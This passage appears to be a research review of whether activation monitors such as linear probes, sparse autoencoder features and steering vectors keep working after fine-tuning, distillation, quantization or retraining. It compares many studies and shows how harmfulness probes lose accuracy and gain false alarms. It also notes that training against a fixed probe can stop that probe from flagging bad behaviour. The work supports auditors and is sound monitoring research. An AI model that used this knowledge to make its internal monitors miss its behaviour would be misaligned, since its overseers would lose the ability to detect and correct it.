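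Whether to compare units or directions may depend on the part of the network. Theus and colleagues rotated the residual stream but still paired the hidden neurons inside each layer one to one. When they trained the alignment further, those pairs stayed essentially the same, and nearly all the improvement came from adjusting the rotation. Transferring a monitor on a hidden neuron to another network would then still require finding the matching neuron, while transferring a probe on the residual stream would require only the rotation.

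## Does a monitored feature survive fine-tuning?

A fine-tuned model keeps its parent's unit numbering. On one view, matching is therefore unnecessary, and an auditor should run the old monitor on the fine-tuned model and check whether it still works.

Swapping two units would leave the loss unchanged, so training should not favor a swap. Sweeney notes that no theorem rules out such swaps, but they seem to be rare.

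### Do units keep their numbers?

To find out, Sweeney matched the units of parent models to those of their descendants as if the numbering were unknown, and counted how often a residual-stream unit's best match had the same number. This was true of 96.2 percent of units for Qwen2.5-1.5B and a descendant trained further on mathematics, and 100 percent for several models and their chat versions, which are trained further to follow instructions.

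The pattern is regular enough to reveal a model's ancestry. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a reasoning model descended from the mathematics model, and every one of its units matched the unit with the same number in that model. Between 90 and 92 percent of its units matched this way in three other Qwen2.5 models of the same size, but only 0.2 percent did in Qwen2-1.5B, which was trained separately.

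However, a unit that keeps its number after fine-tuning, because it is still the best available match for the original, can still behave quite differently. In the mathematics pair, the median absolute correlation between matched units was only 0.30, and a correlation of that size accounts for 9 percent of a unit's variance.

Sweeney also moved working components between the two models, either leaving the numbering alone or applying a map fitted to activations on Wikipedia text:

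| Component moved | Numbering kept | Fitted reordering | Fitted reordering with signs | Fitted rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter, mathematics model to base (accuracy) | 0.844 | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.833 |
| LoRA adapter, base to mathematics model (accuracy) | 0.654 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.653 |
| SAE, base to mathematics model (error, lower is better) | 0.673 | 0.817 | 0.942 | 1.115 |
| Steering vector, base to mathematics model (effect) | 1.176 | 1.133 | 1.144 | 1.342 |
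| Steering vector, mathematics model to base (effect) | 0.938 | 0.891 | 0.851 | 0.794 |

For the adapters, the choice hardly mattered. For the SAE, every fitted map increased the error, and the rotation pushed it above 1, which is worse than replacing each activation vector with the average. One likely reason is that the maps contained false corrections. The signed map reversed 29 units, and none of those reversals reappeared in all three of the other text samples Sweeney tried.

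The old SAE worked best on the mathematics model with the old numbering, but its error was still 0.673, more than double its error of 0.301 on the model it came from. A new SAE trained on the mathematics model had an error of 0.329. The old SAE's error rose even though nearly all the units had kept their numbers during fine-tuning.

### Matching through saved checkpoints

Sometimes an auditor needs a match, for instance because someone renumbered a model's units and lost the record. Matching the first checkpoint directly to the last may fail if the model has changed a lot. Sweeney therefore tried matching each saved checkpoint to the next and chaining the results. If unit 17 in the first checkpoint matches unit 203 in the second, and unit 203 matches unit 88 in the third, then unit 17 in the first is matched to unit 88 in the third.

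To have a correct answer to compare with, Sweeney gave each fine-tuning run a random signed permutation at the start and recorded it. There were nine runs per model, on three kinds of text, with a checkpoint every two steps. The task was to match the final models of two runs, and the chain went back from one to their shared starting model and forward to the other. The percentages of units matched correctly were:

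| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 200 steps | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 1,500 steps | Llama-3.2-1B, 200 steps | Llama-3.2-1B, 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct match of the final models | 61.3 | 60.3 | 70.8 | 70.3 |
| Chain of matches | 96.2 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 66.9 |
| Recorded renumbering, kept unchanged | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Chaining works well on Qwen because neighboring checkpoints are nearly identical, so each unit's correct match is easy to find. But errors accumulate along the chain. If each of 750 steps mismatched a random 0.1 percent of the units, only about 47 percent would still be matched correctly at the end.

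On Llama, the errors came in bursts. In the worst run, 728 of the 750 matches were perfect, but two matches shortly after step 300 misplaced 1,901 and 2,017 of the 2,048 units. Nearly all the later matches were perfect, but they carried these errors forward, so the chain ended with 0.29 percent of the units correct.

Direct matching may work better with more text, since these fits used only about 500 tokens. For one pair of Qwen runs after 200 steps, direct matching found 28 percent of the partners with 39 tokens, 99.4 percent with 7,873, and all of them with 33,678. An auditor could therefore try more text before setting up a chain of 1,500 matches.

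The recorded renumbering scores 100 percent because Sweeney renumbered the units once, at the start, and counted a match as correct if it agreed with that renumbering. The experiment measures the mistakes of matching methods. It can't show whether a unit's function changed during training, because a match that agreed with the record would count as correct even if the function had changed. For developers who have the record, the result supports continuing to use it.

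### Running an old probe on a new model

The direct test is to run the unchanged monitor on the descendant and measure how well it works. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) does this for probes that detect harmful requests. It covers four base models and two descendants of each: the developer's chat model and a distilled model. DeepSeek made the distilled models by fine-tuning the base models on 800,000 samples curated with R1, its larger reasoning model.

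Tsatsos trained each probe on XSTest, whose 450 prompts use the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests. For example, "kill" appears in a question about killing a Python process and in another about killing a person. Each probe reads the residual stream at one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Tsatsos tested each probe only on types of prompt that were not in its training data.

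To measure how far a descendant had moved, Tsatsos took the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt in each model, and computed the angle between the two directions. The last three columns give the AUROC:

| Descendant | Angle | Old probe on the base model | Old probe on the descendant | New probe on the descendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
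| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

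The directions turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.027 and rose more often than it fell. A new probe trained on the descendant did somewhat better in every case. Results were similar on 1,974 prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, where the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

How can a direction turn by 35 degrees without hurting the probe? Part of the answer is that AUROC is not very sensitive to such a turn. Suppose the probe's scores for safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, whose centers are d′ widths (standard deviations) apart. Then

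AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the safe and unsafe prompts form equal round clouds, turning the direction by an angle θ multiplies d′ by cos θ. For 30 degrees that is 0.87, which lowers an AUROC of 0.90 only to about 0.87.

On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the available separation, more than the 82 to 86 percent predicted from the angles. A probe doesn't measure movement perpendicular to its weights, which could explain the difference. For example, if the gap between the average safe and unsafe prompts changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.58), it turns by 30 degrees, but a probe with weights (1, 0) still measures a gap of 1.

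Distillation also turned directions unrelated to safety by similar amounts. Tsatsos tested this with 38 control directions built from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How". The angle between two directions is therefore a poor substitute for running the probe.

### Thresholds and false alarms

AUROC depends only on how scores rank against one another, not on the alarm threshold, so an auditor who looked only at AUROC would have missed the extra false alarms that Tsatsos found on the distilled models. The OR-Bench set contains 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are benign. At the default threshold of zero, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of these prompts on the base models and 38 to 68 percent on the distilled ones.

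Thresholds also failed to carry over from one set of prompts to another, even when the model stayed the same. Tsatsos set each base model's threshold to catch 90 percent of the unsafe XSTest prompts. The same thresholds caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. An old threshold can therefore fail because the model has changed or because users have started to write differently, and an auditor would need to test old prompts on the new model to tell which.

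The false alarms also make it less clear what survived fine-tuning. A classifier given only the text of the prompts reached 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640, and the probes on the base models scored only 0.03 to 0.20 higher. To the extent that a probe detects alarming words, its survival is unsurprising, because fine-tuning doesn't change the words in the prompt.

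### Updates that broke the probe

Other probes did much worse. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four properties on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. Some updates only quantized the model, meaning that they stored its weights with fewer bits. Others added a LoRA adapter, either separately, merged into the weights, or trained on top of a quantized model (QLoRA). Across layers and training samples, this gave 2,520 combinations:

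| Update | Share losing at least 0.05 AUROC | Share falling below 0.70 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization only | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The probes mostly kept working after quantization, which aims to preserve the network's function. Adapters often degraded the probes' performance, even though an adapter changes far fewer parameters than distillation does.

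The share of probes losing at least 0.05 varied widely with the property being monitored: 57 percent for personal information in a prompt, 36 percent for harmful requests, 21 percent for high-stakes situations and 8 percent for telling unsafe requests from safe ones that look similar. The probes for that last property used XSTest, the same prompts Tsatsos used. The two studies therefore agree on the property they both tested, and Tsatsos's good results may reflect the choice of XSTest as much as the effect of distillation.

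Some of the difference between properties probably comes from the AUROC scale. The probes that broke most often had also worked least well before the update. The median AUROC was 0.848 for personal information, compared with 0.993 for XSTest. By the formula above, losing a fifth of the separation lowers AUROC by 0.05 from the first value but only 0.02 from the second.

A small fall in AUROC can matter when the monitored behavior is rare, because nearly all traffic is then harmless and the monitor has to run at a low false-alarm rate. Across all updates, the median probe for harmful requests lost 0.024 AUROC, but at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the median share of harmful requests caught fell by 10 percentage points.

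The information had mostly survived. Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 of the combinations, and the median probe recovered 98 percent of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The auditor runs both models on the same texts, fits a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 stale probes that Duan tried it on. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of the loss, which is fairly lenient, but the typical probe recovered much more. The probes for personal information had fallen about 0.13 to 0.15 below their old AUROC, and the repair brought them roughly back to it.

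*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a more extreme case. The performance of probes fitted to models fell nearly to chance within 1,500 steps of further training. An affine map, again fitted without labels, fully restored it in all nine cases.

These repairs seem to contradict Sweeney, whose fitted maps did more harm than good. The kind of map probably matters. Sweeney allowed only reorderings, sign changes and rotations, all of which preserve lengths and angles. Dingeto found that a rotation recovered only about half the loss, and that recovering the rest required stretching about 16 to 64 directions. The component also matters. A probe depends on one direction being mapped correctly, whereas an SAE must reconstruct the whole vector, so errors anywhere in the map degrade its output.

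### The same dictionary, different features

Early results on SAEs were encouraging. According to Tsatsos, Connor Kissane and colleagues applied an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version in 2024. They replaced the chat model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict the next word remained. The base-model SAE preserved 98.85 percent, compared with 99.01 percent for an SAE trained on the chat model. But for a small Gemma model, the base-model SAE reconstructed the chat version's activations poorly.

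A good reconstruction shows that the old directions can still describe the new activations, but not that each feature is active on the same texts as before. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) examined the two separately in six pairs of base and chat models, using SAEs with 65,536 features, of which 100 were active on each token.

The old dictionaries still worked well, and fine-tuning reduced their accuracy less than a change of text did. The variance they failed to explain rose by about 5 percent when the text changed from web pages to conversations, and by another 2 to 3 percent when the chat model replaced the base model.

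Galichin's team then ran both models on the same web text and selected the tokens on which the activation vectors differed most, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) These were 13 to 17 percent of the tokens, depending on the layer. For each one, they computed

overlap = features active in both models / features active in either model

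and got values from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features in each model, that means only 18 to 67 of them were the same. The team calls this feature drift: the directions stay in use, but each becomes active at different times or to a different degree.

The overlap describes the tokens with the largest changes, so typical tokens presumably changed less. The SAE keeps only the 100 strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change can remove the feature in 100th place. Some of the lost overlap may come from features near that cutoff, while strong features stay active.

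Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, shows how far activations and features can diverge. Chopra fine-tuned a small chat model, Gemma 3 1B, on several tasks and compared it with the original through an SAE made for the original model. After 2,000 training examples, the cosine similarities were:

| Task | Activations, layer 7 | SAE features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | SAE features, layer 22 |
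|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

This SAE sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, which helps explain the gap. Suppose an activation vector has a component of 10 that most texts share and a component of 1.1 along a monitored feature whose threshold is 1. If fine-tuning lowers the second component to 0.9, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is still above 0.999, but the feature drops from 1.1 to 0. A linear probe on the same direction would have shown only a small decline.

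High similarity between raw activations is weak reassurance also because a few units in the residual stream have very large values that dominate the result. Tsatsos saw the raw cosine for one pair of directions vary from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts used, and chose not to interpret it.

### How refusal came to use other features

Galichin and colleagues also studied harmful requests, which Gemma-2-2B's chat version refuses but its base version was not trained to refuse. In each version, they picked the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists.

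To see whether the features affected behavior, the team tried to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction, which is its average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. They combined the 64 features from each list as well as they could, then removed the resulting direction from the chat model's activations or added it:

| Direction built from | Safe replies to harmful requests after removal | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
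|---|---|---|
| The chat model's 64 features | about 10% | about 50% |
| The base model's 64 features | about 70% | under 5% |

Before the intervention, all the replies to harmful requests were safe. Removing the direction built from the chat model's features reduced safety as much as removing the true refusal direction, even though the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.51.

An auditor who chose a harmfulness monitor from the base model's list would probably have picked a feature that is missing from the chat model's list. That feature may still respond to harmful requests and have only dropped in rank, for example from 50th to 100th. The chat model also received text in its usual conversation format, while the base model received plain text ending in a line break, so some features may appear on only one list because of the format rather than the fine-tuning.

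### Reinforcement learning and heavier retraining

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones, has changed features less than other fine-tuning in the experiments so far. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Du, Tang and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics and followed the model's features through 13 checkpoints. They trained a single SAE on activations from all the checkpoints, so each feature number referred to the same direction throughout.

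Only about ten features changed substantially, and the largest change was nearly five times as great near the output (layer 27) as at layer 6. The features that grew stronger mostly marked formatting, such as the start of a new step or the edge of a formula. When Du's team added these directions to the original model, its rate of correct answers in the required format rose from 5 percent to 19 percent, close to the trained model's 17.5 percent. The directions therefore had much the same effect in the original model as in the trained one.

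These findings don't extend easily to rare safety features, because Du's team measured each feature's average activity. The training was also short. Tsatsos found that reinforcement learning had left activations almost unchanged in some publicly released models, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998, and so could not use those models to test whether a probe survives change.

At the other extreme is CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, fine-tuned it to classify photographs and compared the results with the original, using an SAE trained on the original:

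| Model | CKA with the original | Variance the old SAE fails to explain | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changed activations | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the old dictionary useless, even though the model had inherited all its units from the original. The last row matters more for auditors because the penalized model was practically the same as the original by CKA and by reconstruction, yet about a third of the active features differed. Anthropic used reconstruction, among other checks, before reusing an SAE on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The CLIP results show that a model can pass this check while many individual features change.

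Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, goes further and argues that adapters work in directions that the old dictionary misses, but the evidence is weak. An SAE failed to reconstruct the difference between the adapted and original activations, but it had been trained on whole activation vectors, which are also what a monitor reads. New SAEs trained on the differences had features that looked unrelated to the old ones, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.071, where random directions would give about 0.067. The adapters could be using new directions, or many of the new features could have learned nothing.

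### Why the results differ

The amount of training alone is a poor predictor of whether a monitored feature survives fine-tuning. Within a single run, longer training moves features further. In Chopra's logical-inference model, the similarity at layer 22 fell from 0.740 after 400 examples to 0.557 after 2,000. But this pattern does not hold across studies, since adapters often broke Duan's probes while Tsatsos's probes survived distillation on 800,000 samples.

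One possible reason is that the probes read different tokens. Duan used the last token of a prompt in chat format, just before the model replies, and fine-tuning on replies may change the activations at that position most. Tsatsos averaged over eight tokens of plain text. In a small check by Duan, probes on replies lost more AUROC (0.082) than probes on prompts (0.030).

The aim of the training matters too, but training on a behavior doesn't always damage the probes for it. Duan's adapters for removing personal information did the most damage to the probes for personal information, while adapters trained on refusals left the XSTest probes largely intact. A developer may also train a model to lower a monitor's score. According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training against a fixed probe can make that probe stop flagging bad behavior, even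 though a new probe can still separate the good cases from the bad.

Both Chopra and Du's team found larger changes in late layers than in early ones, which suggests placing a monitor in an early layer if that layer contains the property. But Duan's adapters damaged probes at most depths, and QLoRA did the most harm in the middle layers, so an early probe needs retesting too.

The most consistent difference is that whole directions survive fine-tuning better than sparse features. A linear probe sums hundreds or thousands of small contributions, and many of the changes from fine-tuning cancel out or lie in directions the probe doesn't read. An SAE feature has an activation cutoff and competes with similar features that can take its place. This gives developers who expect to fine-tune often some reason to prefer probes, although an SAE may be the only option for a behavior with no labeled examples.

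### What each study tested

A monitored feature can stay the same in three ways: it can respond to the same inputs, have the same effect on the output, or keep its old alarm threshold. Most of the studies tested only whether it responds to the same inputs:

| Study | Same inputs | Same effect on the output | Same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeney | Correlations on general text | Steering vectors for sentiment | Not tested |
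| Tsatsos | Held for harmful requests | Not tested | More false alarms on distilled models |
| Duan | Often failed after fine-tuning, but repairable | Not tested | Not tested |
| Dingeto | Failed, but repairable | Not tested | Not tested |
| Galichin and colleagues | Changed for many features | Tested in the chat model only | Not tested |
| Chopra | Changed, most in late layers | Not tested | Not tested |
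| Morelli and colleagues | Changed for many features | Not tested | Not tested |
| Du and colleagues | Average activity changed for a few features | Similar for formatting features | Not tested |

Testing whether a direction has the same effect in both models requires intervening on it in both. Sweeney's steering-vector experiment comes closest to this for an ordinary fine-tuned model. A vector from the base model had an effect of 1.176 in the mathematics model, about 69 percent of the 1.716 measured for a newly made vector. Galichin's team intervened only in the chat model, so its results show that the listed features affect refusal there, but not whether fine-tuning gave them that effect.

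Only Tsatsos applied an old threshold to a new model, and false alarms increased even though the AUROC barely changed. Duan's measurements at a 1 percent false-alarm rate do not show whether an old threshold still works, because holding that rate constant generally means choosing a new threshold for each model.

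## Does a good match show that two features mean the same?

Developers can often reuse an SAE on a fine-tuned model and keep its feature numbers. But they also train new SAEs for another layer, for a later checkpoint, or to repeat an earlier run. Feature 500 of one SAE does not correspond to feature 500 of another, so the features have to be matched. A matching algorithm returns a partner and a score for each feature. Whether a high score means that two features share a meaning depends on what the score compares: their weights, the inputs that activate them, or their effects on the model.

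### Matching features by their weights

An SAE feature has encoder weights, which determine how strongly it responds to an activation vector, and a decoder direction, which it adds when the SAE rebuilds that vector. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2025) introduced SAE Match, which uses both to match features in different layers of a model without running the model on any text. It pairs the features one to one so that the total squared difference between their weights is as small as possible, which is a linear assignment problem.

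Activation vectors tend to get longer from layer to layer, and SAE Match has to allow for this. The team used SAEs made for Google's Gemma 2 language models, which set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold θ. If d is the decoder direction, the smallest contribution the feature can make is θd. SAE Match compares these scaled vectors instead of the directions alone, and it divides the encoder weights by θ so that the SAE's output stays the same. The scaling can change which partner wins. Take a feature with direction (1, 0) and θ = 2, and two candidates in the next layer:

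| Candidate | Direction | θ | Scaled vector | Squared distance from (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | (1, 0) | 6 | (6, 0) | 16 |
| B2 | (0.8, 0.6) | 2 | (1.6, 1.2) | 1.6 |

Comparing directions alone would favor B1, which points exactly the same way. With scaling, B2 is closer.

To test the pairs, the team gave a language model short descriptions of the two features, written by GPT-4o, and asked whether they meant the same, might mean the same or were different. The team made about 1,600 comparisons, following 100 features through 16 layers. Scaling increased the share of pairs labelled as having the same meaning, and pairs with smaller weight differences tended to have more similar descriptions. One pair linked two features for sports players and their statistics. Another linked "linguistic structures" with "historical events and timelines", because the assignment has to pair every feature.

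In roughly the first ten layers, the judge rated almost no pairs as having the same meaning. Matched features in those layers were still sometimes active together, so the pairs were not all meaningless. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that early features may each respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. A judge that reads only descriptions might therefore reject a well-matched pair because its features were poorly described.

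### Matching features by where they are active

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, argue that a single vector leaves out too much of a feature's meaning. They represent a feature as a set of weighted points, one for each of the tokens on which it is most active. Each point is the model's activation vector at that token, and its weight is the token's share of the feature's total activation over those tokens.

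The method then compares two clouds by their Wasserstein distance, the total cost of the best transport plan between them. Here the mass is on tokens instead of units, and each pair of features has its own plan. When the features come from different layers, the method takes all the vectors from one layer. For example, if it uses layer-12 vectors and a layer-13 feature is active on the word "poison", that feature's cloud contains the layer-12 vector for the word.

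Comparing two features by their average vectors can miss differences in where they are active. Suppose, in one dimension, that feature A is equally active on tokens at −1 and 1, and feature B is active only on tokens at 0. Both averages are 0, but the Wasserstein distance is 1, because all of A's mass has to move by 1 to match B's.

The method matches each feature to the one at the smallest distance. Multiplying a feature's activations by a constant leaves its cloud unchanged, so features with different scales can still match. Cao and colleagues prove that the method finds the true nearest feature if the gap between the best and second-best candidates is more than twice the largest sampling error. But the nearest feature may still have a very different meaning, and the clouds leave out every token on which a feature is only weakly active.

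For 100 sampled features per setting, a language model wrote a caption for each feature from its active tokens and then judged whether matched captions were similar. The table gives the percentage of matches that it called similar:

| Layers matched | Semantic transport | Cosine similarity of decoder directions | SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
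| Gemma-2-2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

Matching features by direction worked nearly as well as optimal transport on GPT-2 but much worse on Gemma. One likely reason is that the GPT-2 SAEs read the residual stream, which carries the same vector from layer to layer, so a direction can keep its meaning. The Gemma SAEs read what one part of each layer adds to that stream, and two layers need not use the same directions for the same purpose.

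The judging favors semantic transport, because the captions and the matches both come from the tokens on which the features are active. Cao and colleagues therefore also replaced each feature with its match when rebuilding the model's activations, and measured the model's loss at predicting text. For layers 12 and 13 of Gemma, the losses were 2.74784 with semantic transport, 2.74774 with decoder directions and 2.74781 with SAE Match. The team takes its competitive losses as evidence that it found features with the same function. They are very weak evidence, because the loss is practically the same whether the judge accepts 59 percent of the matches or 17 percent.

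A test with people was more informative. The researchers looked at features that are active on the equals sign in sums such as "5 + 3 =", and plotted each feature's activation for all 100 sums of two single digits. A feature for "the first number is 5" appears as a single row in the plot. Volunteers ranked the candidate matches for 100 features without knowing which method had produced each one, and they ranked semantic transport's matches well above those of the other methods. The plots covered every possible input for these sums, but nobody could list every possible request for help with a cyberattack.

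### Identical directions, unrelated inputs

A decoder direction shows what a feature adds to the reconstruction, but the encoder decides when it does so. Suppose a feature's decoder direction stays at (1, 0) while its encoder weights change from (1, 0) to (0, 1):

| Activation vector | Feature before | Feature after |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 3 |

The two versions have a decoder cosine of 1, but on each of these inputs only one of them is active.

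Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, found a similar gap in a real SAE with 2,048 features, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Yang compared checkpoints of the SAE as it trained, keeping the language model fixed. With the best one-to-one matching of decoder directions, the average cosine was at least 0.984 between consecutive checkpoints and 0.895 even between the untrained and finished SAEs. When Yang matched features by their activations on 50,000 tokens instead, the similarity between the untrained and finished SAEs was only 0.13.

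Yang gives two reasons for the high decoder scores. The first is that the directions move little during training, which fits the cosine of 0.895, a turn of about 26 degrees. The second is that any two large sets of random directions can be paired almost perfectly. This cannot be right for an SAE of this size, because in a space with 768 dimensions, the closest of 2,048 random directions to a given direction has a cosine of only about 0.12 with it. The directions' shared starting point therefore explains the high score better.

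Yang matches activation patterns because they show which tokens a feature responds to, which is what a feature's name normally describes. Decoder similarity is least reliable when two SAEs started from the same random directions, because the similarity can be left over from that shared start even if the features didn't learn the same thing.

### Following features through a model's training

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, also matched features by their activations, but across checkpoints of a language model during training. They took seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, from the untrained model to the final one at step 143,000, and trained a separate SAE for each of four layers at every checkpoint. They then correlated features at neighboring checkpoints over 20,000 tokens, used the Hungarian algorithm to find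 the best one-to-one assignment, and kept only pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5.

The cutoff is lenient, since a correlation of 0.5 accounts for 25 percent of a feature's variance. This matters more when the matches form a chain. If feature A has a correlation of 0.5 with B, and B has the same correlation with C, the correlation between A and C can be anything from −0.5 to 1. For the longest-lived features, however, the team also compared early activations directly with final ones, and the correlations were already high after 1,000 steps.

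Broadly active features were much more likely to survive. The researchers ranked the features at step 1,000 by how widely their activity was spread. In Pythia-160M, they could follow 43 percent of the top quarter to the end of training, compared with 0.6 percent of the bottom quarter. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38 and 0.4 percent. A feature for a rare kind of harmful request would be narrow, and it might not enter these statistics at all, because the researchers excluded features active on fewer than 0.5 percent of the tokens.

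About 50 features in each model kept a match across at least four of the six checkpoints after the start. To test their importance, the team removed them all at once and measured the rise in the model's loss, in nats (the final loss of Pythia-160M was about 2.9 nats). For comparison, it removed similar numbers of two other kinds of feature:

| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
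| Long-lived and broad | +0.90 | +0.52 |
| Short-lived but broad | +0.57 | +0.14 |
| Narrow, with no features nested under them | −0.01 | +0.24 |

The long-lived features mattered most in both models, although in the smaller one the uncertainty ranges of the first two rows overlap. But in Pythia-160M, removing the 32 long-lived features that a language model could label with reasonable confidence raised the loss by only 0.001, while removing the other 19, mostly fragments of characters and formatting, raised it by 0.91. The ablations therefore show that persistent features matter as a group, but they are not evidence that a feature with a readable label kept its function.

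Another experiment separated what a feature responds to from what it does. The team took the long-lived features of the final Pythia-160M and replaced their decoder directions with those from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the features. So although these features were already active on much the same tokens at step 1,000 as at the end of training, their decoder directions were still wrong for the final model. Matching features by their activations alone would not have revealed this difference.

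### A second SAE for the same model

Stecher's team trained a new SAE at every checkpoint, so a feature could disappear either because the model had dropped it or because the new SAE divided the same activations differently. Training two SAEs on one unchanged model isolates the second cause.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared two SAEs for Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 features. The SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose matched the features twice, by encoder weights and by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of the features qualified, even though a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees.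 For larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

Comparing SAEs from more seeds only slowly reduced the share of features without a match. With nine SAEs, about 35 percent of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the others. The features that fired least often tended to be unshared. Many unshared features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words.

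A missing match is therefore weak evidence that a new model has lost a feature, since more than half the features can lack a counterpart even when the model hasn't changed. Sharing a seed can also make matches look misleadingly good. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma SAEs of the kind used to test SAE Match had started from the same seed, and they think SAE Match's good results probably depend on this. The shared seed can't be the whole explanation, because features with the same number in neighboring layers had very different weights until SAE Match reordered them. But those results don't show how well the method works on SAEs with different seeds.

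In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 75 percent, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable features were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, against 0.44 percent for the stable ones, and more often responded to surface details such as parts of words. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity.

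Together, though, the unstable features of different SAEs spanned much the same subspace. The SAEs seem to have learned different axes within it. This supports comparing subspaces instead of single features, because the information behind a feature with no match may still be present, spread over several features of the other SAE. The unstable features have little effect on the average loss, but that doesn't make them safe to ignore, because a feature for rare requests would also have little effect.

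### Removing a feature and its match

In November 2026, Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested matched features by their effects. The models were DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn photographs into vectors, rather than language models. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 features from each, and matched them by decoder direction to features in the other four. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, Li removed the first feature and recorded the change δ in the model's output, then restored it, removed its match and recorded the change δ′. The output error compares the two:

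output error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

The sums run over the test images. An error of 0 means that both removals had the same effect. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, so a match could pass even if its effect was the same in kind but half as large.

| Model and layer | All pairs that passed | Strong matches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 304 of 512 (59%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 1,057 of 1,338 (79%) |
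| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE | 70% | 1,790 of 2,016 (89%) |

A match is strong if its encoder and decoder cosines are both above 0.7. No weaker match passed in these settings, so the cosines carry information about effects. But 11 to 41 percent of strong matches failed, depending on the setting.

Li also made copies of the SAEs in which every feature kept its decoder direction but received another feature's encoder weights. All the matched directions then had a cosine of exactly 1, but all 640 pairs failed the causal test, which confirms the encoder example above.

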